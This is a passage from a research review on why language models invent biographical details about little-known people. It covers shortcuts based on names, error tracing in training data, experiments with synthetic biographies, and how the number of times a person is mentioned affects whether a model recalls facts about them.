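Here P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The error also grew with model size and with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinctive part. In a biography, the distinctive part is a name a few tokens long, and thousands of other biographies share the wording around it. But real names carry clues that random tokens don't, so the exact law may not apply to them.

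A model can invent a person's gender in the same way. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of female AI scientists, whom the training text mentions less often than male ones, so the model may ignore the word "female". A biography that begins with "AI scientist" may therefore continue with "he" unless the first name is clearly a woman's.

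### Facts that belong to somebody else

GPT-2 XL gave "philosophy" as the field of work of Nina Schopenhauer and "anthropology" as that of Roch Chagnon, though both people are invented. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the model confused them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

Shared full names cause a more serious problem. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses 500 ambiguous names, which average 4.6 Wikipedia pages each, to elicit biographies that combine true statements about different people. These errors are hard to catch because a reader who looks up one of the statements will find a source that confirms it.

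A model can also produce a detail because it often appears near a word in the prompt. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* describes a prompt about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name starts with "El". The correct continuation was Elvis Crespo, but the model wrote Elton John. The paper scores this association by dividing the probability of the output when the trigger words are in the prompt by its overall probability, then taking the logarithm. If some words make "Elton John" twenty times as likely, the score is log 20, or about 3.

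*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* tested whether the triggers mattered by keeping half of each prompt, replacing the rest with other text and checking whether the same false detail came back. The post-trained version of OLMo-7B repeated the false detail in 42.5% of cases on average across seven tasks, but in only 17.3% for biographies. Across the tasks, the rates correlated (0.72) with how often the trigger and the false detail appeared in the same training documents. The low rate for biographies may mean that many of their false details depend more on chance or on earlier sentences of the output than on particular words in the prompt.

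*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) offers a reason for such borrowing. Language models tend to learn which words occur together and are worse at learning how the things those words refer to are related.

### Fame is not the whole explanation

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent post-trained models choose the more famous candidate, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat.

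The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, judging by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia pages. Every model made fewer errors on those questions. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The models also often had the facts they needed. For 36% to 80% of the questions they got wrong, depending on the model and setting, they answered correctly when asked about each scientist separately. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading association is with a specific attribute, such as an award or an institution.

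Part of the result may have a simpler cause. The deciding fact always concerned the wrong scientist, and a model is more likely to have learned that fact if the scientist is famous. When a biography prompt contains an unknown name, the model has no such fact to use.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines the attributes themselves. One question describes a musician who was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton. Both men were associated with the label, and the researchers suggest that the model connects it more strongly with Clapton.

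They found similar imbalances among scientists. When they had a model describe two scientists who shared an attribute, it mentioned the attribute more often for one of them. The gap averaged 34 percentage points on questions the model had got wrong and 32 points on questions it had got right. A strong association is therefore normal, and it causes an error only when it outweighs the other evidence in the prompt.

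A further experiment tested where the associations come from. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people, each pair sharing four facts, and trained three existing models on them, repeating one of the shared facts more often for one person than for the other. All three models then favoured the person for whom the fact had appeared more often, though the effect was large in Ministral-3 and small in Llama-3.2.

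Both papers tested a choice between two named people, and Hu and colleagues say that open-ended fabrication is outside their scope. Neither paper tested whether a model is more likely to give an invented person named Schopenhauer the profession of a famous Schopenhauer than that of an obscure one.

### An invented biography, detail by detail

The following continuation is an illustration and didn't come from a model:

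"Halvor Ellensvik (born 14 March 1951) is a Norwegian former ski jumper. He was born in Oslo and competed at the 1976 Winter Olympics in Innsbruck, where he finished eleventh."

| Detail | Likely source | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| A birth date in brackets | The template of an encyclopedia entry | Ask for an obituary instead |
| 14 March | Chance | Sample again and see whether the date changes |
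| Norwegian, "he" | The name | Substitute a Vietnamese woman's name |
| Oslo | The usual birthplace for Norwegians in the training text | Try other invented Norwegian names |
| Ski jumper | Possibly Halvor Egner Granerud, a well-known ski jumper, or simply a common occupation in biographies of Norwegians | Change only the first name |
| The 1976 Winter Olympics | The birth year and occupation already in the text | Change 1951 to 1971 |
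| Eleventh place | Chance, within the range of plausible results | Sample again |

Several sources can contribute to one detail. The model may write "ski jumper" partly because of the nationality, partly because of the first name and partly because of the pronoun. Changing one of these would show only how much that one contributes.

### Correct answers that may be guesses

A model can answer correctly by guessing from a person's name. For example, it could guess that Astrid Lindgren was from Sweden. Saynova and colleagues developed a procedure called PRISM to separate recall from such shortcuts and random guesses. They asked the model each question in several wordings.

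An answer counted as a guess if it was among the model's three most likely answers for only one wording of the prompt. For example, Llama 2 7B gave Chicago as the origin of Milton Wright, a real person from Georgia. An answer counted as steady if it was in the top three for at least five wordings. A steady answer isn't necessarily a memory, since GPT-2 XL gave Ukrainian citizenship to Serok Nuvrome, an invented person, in six wordings. To count as recall, a steady answer also had to be correct, concern a subject with enough Wikipedia page views, and pass checks for shortcuts. One check used the prompt "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and looked for the same answer in the model's top ten.

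The researchers applied the checks to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had used to examine how models recall facts. They flagged 510 that the model may have completed using a shortcut: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Only 478 had both a popular enough subject and no sign of a shortcut.

These numbers are rough. A flag shows that a shortcut was available, but the model may also have memorised the fact. The checks also miss some shortcuts, including the one that probably led from Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy. Still, recall, shortcuts and guesses seem to differ inside the models. A small classifier using measurements of the models' internal states could distinguish them from each other and from ordinary non-factual text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance would be 25%.

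### Tracing errors to the training text

HALoGEN classifies errors into three types by what the training text contained: the correct fact (type A, misrecollection), an incorrect or out-of-context version (type B, an error in the data), or neither (type C, fabrication). To assign these types, Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the facts. They needed a different rule for each task.

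| Task | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a US senator studied | A Wikipedia article with the right college is in the collection | The name and the wrong college appear together, and a sample of ten documents supports the claim | The name appears with neither college |
| A meeting between two historical figures whose lives did not overlap | Both people's birth and death dates appear in documents that name them | Both names appear in one document | The dates of at least one person are missing |

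In most of the errors about senators, the models gave a wrong college although the right one was in the collection (type A). For the impossible meetings, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, and type B errors were rare. Invented software packages were different because the models had often seen the name but used it in the wrong place. Between 38% (for OLMo) and 72% (for Llama-3-70B) of the made-up package names were in the text collections, often as the name of a file within someone's own project.

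Ravichander and colleagues also scored biographies of 682 people but did not trace where the errors came from. The senators are the closest substitute, but they are much better documented than an obscure person. Almost every correct answer about the senators is on Wikipedia, so a high share of type A errors is to be expected.

The types are also hard to separate in practice. OLMo was the only model in the tracing study with published training data, so for the others the researchers searched collections that the developers had probably used. A search for a fact can miss text that only implies it. One error can belong to both type A and type B, as when a corpus contains news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and pages from conspiracy websites with the claim that he was born in Kenya. Finding a false statement in the corpus doesn't prove it caused the error.

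Even a correct label doesn't identify where a detail came from. Ellensvik's nationality and birthday would both be type C, although the nationality follows from his name and the birthday is close to random. In type A, the model may have retained nothing of the correct fact, or it may have retained the fact but followed a stronger association.

Tong and colleagues separate those last two cases by testing the model instead of searching the corpus. They asked for each relevant fact separately and repeated the questions. Of the errors on the scientist questions, they attributed 43% to missing knowledge, 35% to a distracting association, 15% to unstable answers and 5% to wrong knowledge. They say the causes can overlap and that they labeled each error only by its dominant pattern. To investigate a wrong college in a Pythia biography, a researcher could search the training text for the right college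 and then ask the model for it in a separate prompt.

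## How biographical facts are memorised during training

Even when a researcher finds a person's correct college in Pythia's training text, the model may name a wrong one when asked separately. Either training left no usable trace of the college, or the model stored it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. The two cases are hard to tell apart for real people, and a web corpus may also contain the researcher's own question. To separate the cases, experimenters invent people, write biographies of them and train models on the biographies.

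### Biographies of invented people

Much of this research uses a method from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They generated 100,000 people with unique full names and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all drawn independently at random. The sixth attribute, city of work, was the location of the employer's headquarters. A program then wrote one sentence per attribute, picking each from about 50 templates. For example, the biography of Anya Briar Forger includes "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

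Forger's name gives no clue that she was born in Princeton, and no text outside the biographies mentions her. A random guess would be right at most 1% of the time, so a model that regularly gives the right birth cities must have learned them from the biographies.

The test also has to rule out recitation of training sentences. *How do language models learn facts?* uses 25 sentence templates for each attribute and holds out five of them for each person. Training may include up to twenty versions of the sentence about someone's employer, and the model then has to complete a version that never appeared in training with that person's name.

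Allen-Zhu and Li test whether a model can answer questions about facts it has seen only in biographies. They first train the model on biographies of a group of people, then train it further on questions and answers about half of them. This second step, called fine-tuning, teaches the model the question format. They then ask it about the other half.

### Storage and extraction

When each person had a single biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, answered no more than a few percent correctly.

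Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and kept the architecture and the training settings the same.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

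More than half of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which the model got right for 33% of people. In the fixed order, the birth date came directly after the name.

To find out why position mattered, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state, the numbers the network computes at each token. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer 99.5% of the time just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had learned which employer follows a given birth date, city, university and field of study, but had not linked the employer to the person's name. A question that contains only the name provides none of those cues. With five varied and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the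 text.

A model has stored a fact if it can produce the fact in some context, such as when given the first half of the original biography. Extraction means getting the model to produce the fact with a prompt that doesn't recreate that context.

Varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. General text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the extra material apparently has to resemble the biographies. Web corpora contain many celebrity biographies, which should help models recall facts about obscure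 people too.

The failure also depends on the order of training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the main training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, and varying the biographies made little difference. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained several existing models, including Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, on 10,000 invented people, either on biographies first and questions afterwards or on both together. The models stored the biographies successfully either way, but those trained on both together scored over 38 percentage points higher on questions about people whose facts they had seen only in biographies.

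Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the model's internal state just before the answer to a question with its state at the same fact in the biography. For one attribute, the two states were similar enough for recall in 76% of cases after mixed training and in 20% after two-stage training. Pretraining on web text is closer to mixed training because the web contains questions and answers as well as articles. But questions and answers made up 80% of the entries in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture, whereas only 2% of the first LLaMA model's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

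### Compact facts and varied documents

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used invented events to test whether models learn most easily from a terse list of facts. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured fact sheet and then a set of documents in five styles, such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. The researchers continued training Llama and Gemma base models on a mixture of 5% invented material and 95% ordinary web text, then gave them multiple-choice questions.

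The models memorised the fact sheets faster than the varied documents, but the varied documents improved their answers to the questions more. The set of fact sheets was much smaller, so the models went through it many more times, which may explain part of the difference.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to isolate factual memorisation. The models improved on questions about events held out of training, though slightly less than on events they had trained on, so some of the gain came from learning what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like. Drawing attributes at random avoids this problem but makes the text less natural.

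### Three phases of learning

*How do language models learn facts?* tracks a 44-million-parameter model throughout its training on synthetic biographies. The paper measures the loss, which is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, only on tokens that state a person's attributes, such as their university. It compares this loss with that of an ideal model that predicts universities from their overall frequency, without information about who attended which. If 200 universities are equally common, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/200, so its loss is ln 200, or about 5.3. A real model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals.

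In a short first phase, the model learned the general statistics, and its loss fell to the level expected without knowledge of any individual. The loss then stayed at that level as the model trained on more biographies. It fell again in the third phase, as the model began to connect names with the right attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. A model stopped on the plateau could write a well-formed biography of anyone in its training data, but the details would be wrong for nearly all of them.

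The researchers attribute the plateau to attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. To predict a person's employer, the model has to carry information from the name to the place where the employer comes next. Until it learns to do this, training corrections are spread over irrelevant words instead of reaching what the model stores about the name.

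Researchers tested this explanation by training a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of a model that had already been through the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than those of an untrained model did, probably because a model at that stage attends mostly to words such as "works for" and too little to the person's name.

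The plateau is shorter when some people appear in the training data more often than others. The researchers made the person ranked i appear with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and at α = 1 the first person appears a hundred times as often as the hundredth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. People who appear often seem to help the model develop its recall mechanism early, and the same mechanism then works for everyone else. This may partly explain why including celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

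An uneven distribution has the disadvantage that rare people appear even less often, so the model learns their attributes more slowly in the third phase. The best distribution was more uneven when training was shorter or the population was larger. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked better than any fixed distribution the researchers tried.

### Confident answers about people the model has not seen

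On the plateau, the model spreads its probability over all universities for every person, which is the right prediction for someone who wasn't in its training data. In the third phase, as the model starts to recall the people it was trained on, it also starts to make confident, wrong predictions about people it never saw.

Suppose a model has to predict which of 200 universities was attended by a person absent from its training text. If it spreads its probability evenly, its penalty is 5.3. If it instead gives one arbitrary university a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among the others, that university will be right for about one person in 200, and the average penalty rises to about 6.0. Training never applies this higher penalty, because these people do not appear in the text.

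The overconfidence may arise because an unseen full name is made up of familiar parts. The researchers drew first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so each part of an unseen name also belongs to people in the training data. The model may then retrieve some of what it has stored about those people, much as GPT-2 XL apparently did with Nina Schopenhauer.

The models were somewhat less confident about unfamiliar people on average across many people, but this doesn't mean that they can recognise each unfamiliar person. The models were also small and trained only on complete biographies.

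### How much training removes the errors

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues measured how much training a model needs before it stops making mistakes about facts it has seen. They trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on millions of facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "born in" and a city. Each fact appeared once in every pass through the data. They then gave the models a subject and a relation to complete, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair.

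Developers usually train language models for one pass or a few over their data, but the models in this study needed at least 20 passes to get close to their lowest hallucination rate. Even the largest model, trained for longest on the smallest dataset (about 6.5 million facts), still got about 5% of the facts it had seen wrong when sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero the rate fell to about 1.5%, but when a relation had several correct objects, such as an article's authors, repeated samples included fewer of them.

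Reducing the rate to 5% required a model roughly ten times as large as the standard Chinchilla rule recommends for that amount of data. The rule is a guideline for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. Adding more facts made a model of a given size worse, whereas more ordinary text usually makes a model better. Learning one person's birth date doesn't help a model learn another's, so each additional fact needs its own share of the model's parameters and training time.

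Every model hallucinated at least 50% of the time on facts missing from its training data. Models memorised the known facts best with extra passes over the data, but those passes eventually raised that rate.

### Biographies hidden in web text

The models in these experiments were trained on little or nothing except facts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues instead inserted invented biographies into ordinary pretraining data. A biography gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, e-mail address, occupation and a 32-character identifier. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, and randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The inserted material, which also included book passages and test questions, made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

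One test for traces of memorisation compares a model's loss on a biography inserted into its training data with its loss on a similar biography that was left out. The table shows how often the inserted biography had the lower loss, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. With no memorisation, the figure would be 50%.

| Times inserted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
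| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

A single appearance left almost nothing that this test could detect. The larger model retained more from the same number of appearances.

Recalling a detail is harder than recognising a text. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included the most surrounding text from the biography, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. When the prompt gave the name and nationality, the model was generally worse at details from later in the biography. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's results with single biographies, where the model needed the preceding sentences to recall a later attribute.

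Results differed for some details. The models reproduced e-mail addresses well from every type of prompt, perhaps because an address such as dora@gmail.com repeats part of the name. They could complete the long identifier when prompted with the full biography, but wrote a generic sentence when given only the name. Wei and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised, since another prompt might succeed where one failed.

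They also trained models on paraphrases, rewording the biography for each planned repetition. With everything but one fact in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the missing fact from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. With only the name in the prompt, it did better than the model trained on exact copies, provided the biography had appeared often enough. So in realistic pretraining too, exact repetition mainly helps a model continue familiar text, while varied wording helps it recall facts from a name. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not generate the facts, so this benefit depended on model size.

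Memorisation also depended on the amount of training data and on when the copies appeared. The same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. The final model had not memorised the copies when they all appeared in the first quarter of training, but when they all appeared in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on copies spread throughout. A model may therefore finish training with nothing memorised about a person mentioned on only a few pages early on.

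*How do language models learn facts?* reports even faster forgetting when an already trained model is trained further on new people only. Within the first few hundred steps, the model forgot much of what it had learned about the old people while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop.

### Rare facts and the average loss

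Developers usually judge a training run by its average loss per token on text held back from training. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, show that this average reveals little about rare facts. They compared training with calculations in BF16, a standard 16-bit number format, and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format that rounds numbers much more coarsely. Their biographies described invented people in nine equal groups, who appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times.

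When the models trained on biographies alone, their final losses differed by only 0.5%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to a fact to reach the same recall. When biographies of 20,000 people were mixed into web text, the losses differed by about 2%, and the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures.

The discrepancy arises because facts that appear more often count for more in the average loss. One person from each of the nine groups gives 511 appearances in total, of which 256 (half) come from the most frequent group and 7 (1.4%) from the three rarest. Both models had learned the frequent facts, so their losses barely differed on half of the fact tokens. For facts seen one to four times, the 4-bit model's loss was higher by 0.67 to 0.85. The gap was 0.32 when every fact had equal weight, but 0.04 when facts were weighted by how often they appeared. Including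 the templates' unchanging words in the average reduced the gap further. In the web-text experiment, the held-back text contained none of the inserted biographies, so the loss on that text could not directly measure the missing facts.

The models also learned rare facts last. On biographies alone, the 4-bit model first fell behind on facts seen 256 times, about a fifth of the way through training. By the middle of training the largest gap was at 16 to 32 exposures, and by the end it was at 2 to 4. The gap is widest for the facts being learned fastest at the time, so this shift shows that the models learned common facts before rare ones. A model can therefore still be learning about the rarest people when its loss curve has nearly flattened.

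The comparison has limits. Part of the deficit came from running the finished model in 4 bits, and the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30 when both models were tested in 16 bits. The models were small, and the researchers simulated the 4-bit arithmetic instead of using hardware built for it. They also tested recall with a sentence template from the training data, so the results concern storage more than extraction. The weighting problem doesn't depend on the number format, though, and would also hide slow learning of rare facts when it had another cause.

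### From invented people to real ones

The difference between storage and extraction probably applies to real people, since it appeared both in models trained only on biographies and in *Hubble*'s ordinary pretraining. Wei and colleagues also inserted passages about real people, taken from the opening sentences of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Sixteen copies were again enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to supply missing details almost every time, provided the prompt included enough of the passage. They did not test these passages with a name-only prompt, so the evidence on extraction from real biographies is less direct.

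Exposure counts from one training setup do not apply to another. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, the largest deficit at the end of training was at 2 to 4 exposures when models trained on biographies alone, and at about 32 when the biographies were mixed into web text. The models in the web-text experiment rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Since the threshold varies this much within one paper, neither figure shows how many times LLaMA 2's training data must mention a person for the model to learn facts about them.

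*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* gives similar reasons for caution about its own figures. Ordinary text repeats facts in different wordings, which probably reduces hallucination, and much larger models might handle unseen facts in ways that small ones can't. The 20 passes and the tenfold increase in size therefore apply to an unusually hard case, where each fact has only one wording and almost no connection to the others.

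Real attributes are also easier to guess than randomly drawn ones. The *Hubble* models not trained on the inserted biographies guessed some nationalities correctly from names alone, because Wei and colleagues had made the names fit the nationalities.

In datasets of invented people, each biography states every attribute, and no two people share a full name. A real person's name may appear on ten pages, of which only one gives a birthplace and two are about somebody else with the same name. The model then has only one chance to learn the birthplace, even though a search for the name would find ten pages.

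## How often a person must appear in the training text

Experimenters who invent a person decide how many biographies of that person go into the training text. To find out how often a real person appears, they have to search hundreds of gigabytes of text for mentions, and the count depends heavily on what they treat as a mention.

### Counting mentions

The simplest way to count how often a person appears is to search for the name as a string of characters. A search for "Michael Shelley" finds pages about both a singer-songwriter and an applied mathematician, and misses sentences that say only "he" or "Shelley".

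Entity linking is meant to tell such people apart by using the words around each name to match it to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linking program over 2.1 terabytes of training text, including the Pile. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For 300 of the questions, they then read one of the counted documents. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained related information, and 40% were irrelevant.

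In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated English Wikipedia more thoroughly. They combined the links added by Wikipedia's editors, entity linking, and coreference resolution, which identifies what words such as "he" and "the team" refer to. They also trained twelve models of up to 1 billion parameters on the annotated text. Over 97% of the passages they retrieved with their annotations were about the right subject, as judged by another language model. When they searched for the standard name instead, this share fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. It fell to 27% when the search ignored capitalization and included nicknames.

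Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views instead, mainly because they are easy to obtain. They warn that page views change over time and may not match how often people write about the subject.

| Measure | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The name as a string | Namesakes | Nicknames and pronouns |
| Linked mentions of the person | Names assigned to the wrong person | People with no database entry |
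| Documents with both person and answer | Documents that mention both for another reason | Text that implies the answer without naming it |
| Sentences with both person and answer | The same, though less often | Sentences that begin with "She" |
| Wikipedia page views | A recent burst of news | People without a page |

Most of these measures work worst for the most obscure people, who have no Wikipedia page or database entry. Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero probably meant a linking error. Nishida and colleagues also dropped zero counts in their study of alternative names, which left 4,284 of their 30,560 fact-name combinations for the analysis of the Pile. The evidence below is therefore mostly about people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

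### The first results

Kandpal and colleagues tested base models on trivia questions, with four solved examples in each prompt. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with 10 relevant documents in the training text and over 55% of those with 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

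Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Their answers therefore showed no sign that questions about rare facts are harder in themselves.

To test whether the documents cause the higher accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus called C4. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had lost only a few.

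The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers looked only at the affected questions, which doesn't remove this effect, but the shorter training is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Because they deleted all the relevant documents at once, the experiment shows that the model needed them, but not how much each one contributed.

Mallen and colleagues wanted a set of questions with more little-known subjects, so they built PopQA. They took about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 16 attributes such as occupation, place of birth and director, and turned each into a question with a fixed template. A purely random selection would have contained too few popular subjects. They therefore kept a fact only if

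f > exp(8R − 6)

where f is the number of times the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, and R is a random number between 0 and 1. A subject whose names occurred once had a 75% chance of passing. Subjects with eight or more occurrences always passed, and those with none never did. The sample was about a quarter of one percent of C4, so even the least popular people in PopQA may be better documented than most private individuals.

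Across ten models, the correlation between answering correctly and the logarithm of page views ranged from about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B to about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. The correlation also depended on the attribute. For questions about countries, accuracy was high and hardly varied with popularity, probably because the models could guess the country from the name. For occupations, authors and directors, accuracy was lower, and in larger models it depended strongly on popularity.

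The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicts accuracy better than page views do. Gottesman and colleagues compared several measures on PopQA, and this joint count had the strongest correlation with accuracy, including for models trained on more than Wikipedia. Pythia-1.4B correctly answered 8.7% of all the PopQA questions they tested, but 67% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when subject and answer shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

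### Whether larger models know rarer facts

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. Their introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example, and the required size differed between model families and question sets. Even the smaller figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. The trend comes from models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, so it is better evidence that increasing size alone is an inefficient remedy than of how large a future model must be.

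Mallen and colleagues found even less benefit from model size. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. Gottesman and colleagues' models were all trained on the same text, and size again helped mainly when the subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages.

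Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, report the opposite pattern. They trained eight models on Wikipedia, a small and a medium-sized one for each of four architectures, and counted the sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its answer. On facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, the small models scored 26% to 29% and the medium-sized ones 29% to 33%. On more frequent facts, all eight scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger models had no consistent advantage.

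The disagreement is partly about what counts as rare, since a fact stated in 900 sentences falls into the lower group here. The test format may matter too, because Christoph and colleagues gave the models one sentence for each possible answer and took the most probable sentence as the model's answer. A larger model may rank the right birthplace above the listed alternatives but still not produce it when writing a biography, where it has no list to choose from. The less encouraging results are therefore probably the better guide for biographies. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still describes failures on rarely mentioned knowledge as persistent, although scaling has improved average performance.

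### The person and the spelling

A person may appear in the training text under a birth name, a pseudonym and several misspellings. Nishida and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy depends on how often the person appears under any name or on how often the spelling used in the question appears. They took alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one from "Stan Covaleski" to the article on the baseball player Stan Coveleski. They used entity linking to count all mentions of each subject (the entity frequency) and the mentions that used one exact spelling (the surface frequency). They counted mentions in the Pile for Pythia and in a 10% sample of the main pretraining data for OLMo 2.

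Both counts correlated with accuracy in every model. For Pythia-12B, the correlation was 0.22 for entity frequency and 0.18 for surface frequency. But the two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers also computed partial correlations, which measure how strongly accuracy correlates with one count after accounting for the other.

| Model and name used | Entity frequency | Surface frequency |
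|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, Wikipedia title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, alternative name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, alternative name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When the question used the title of the person's Wikipedia article, the frequency of that spelling predicted almost nothing beyond what the person's total mentions did, so mentions under other names apparently helped the model answer. When the question used an alternative name, both counts mattered, and in the largest OLMo 2 model the count for that spelling mattered more.

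These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, so a count is a poor predictor of whether any single answer is correct. Neither count shows whether a document states the fact. Other spellings may appear to help partly because people with many mentions also have their birthplaces and occupations stated more often.

The kind of name used clearly affected answers across the 13 models in the study. Answers usually stayed the same when the punctuation or accents changed, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee". They changed more often with aliases and abbreviations, and initials were especially difficult. Misspellings generally fell in between, but misspelling Coveleski's name changed Pythia-12B's answer about his occupation from baseball player to actor.

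Pythia-12B was also poor at recognising that two names belong together. In a yes-or-no test, it answered yes for only 33% of true pairings, and its balanced accuracy across true and false pairings was 52%, where chance is 50%. These scores may partly reflect how badly base models handle yes-or-no questions.

### Why there is no single threshold

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, looked for a threshold for how often a fact must appear in the training text before OLMo-7B can recall it. They asked the model about 1,197 facts in twelve languages and counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer as written in each language. For each language, they chose the count that best separated facts the model recalled from facts it didn't.

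| Language | Best cut-off | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The English cut-off of 108 predicts recall only slightly better than always predicting success would, because the model recalled about 80% of the facts in English. The cut-offs for Spanish and French are low partly because a name like "Paris" is the same in English, so the model could draw on English text, and the counts for these languages also include English documents.

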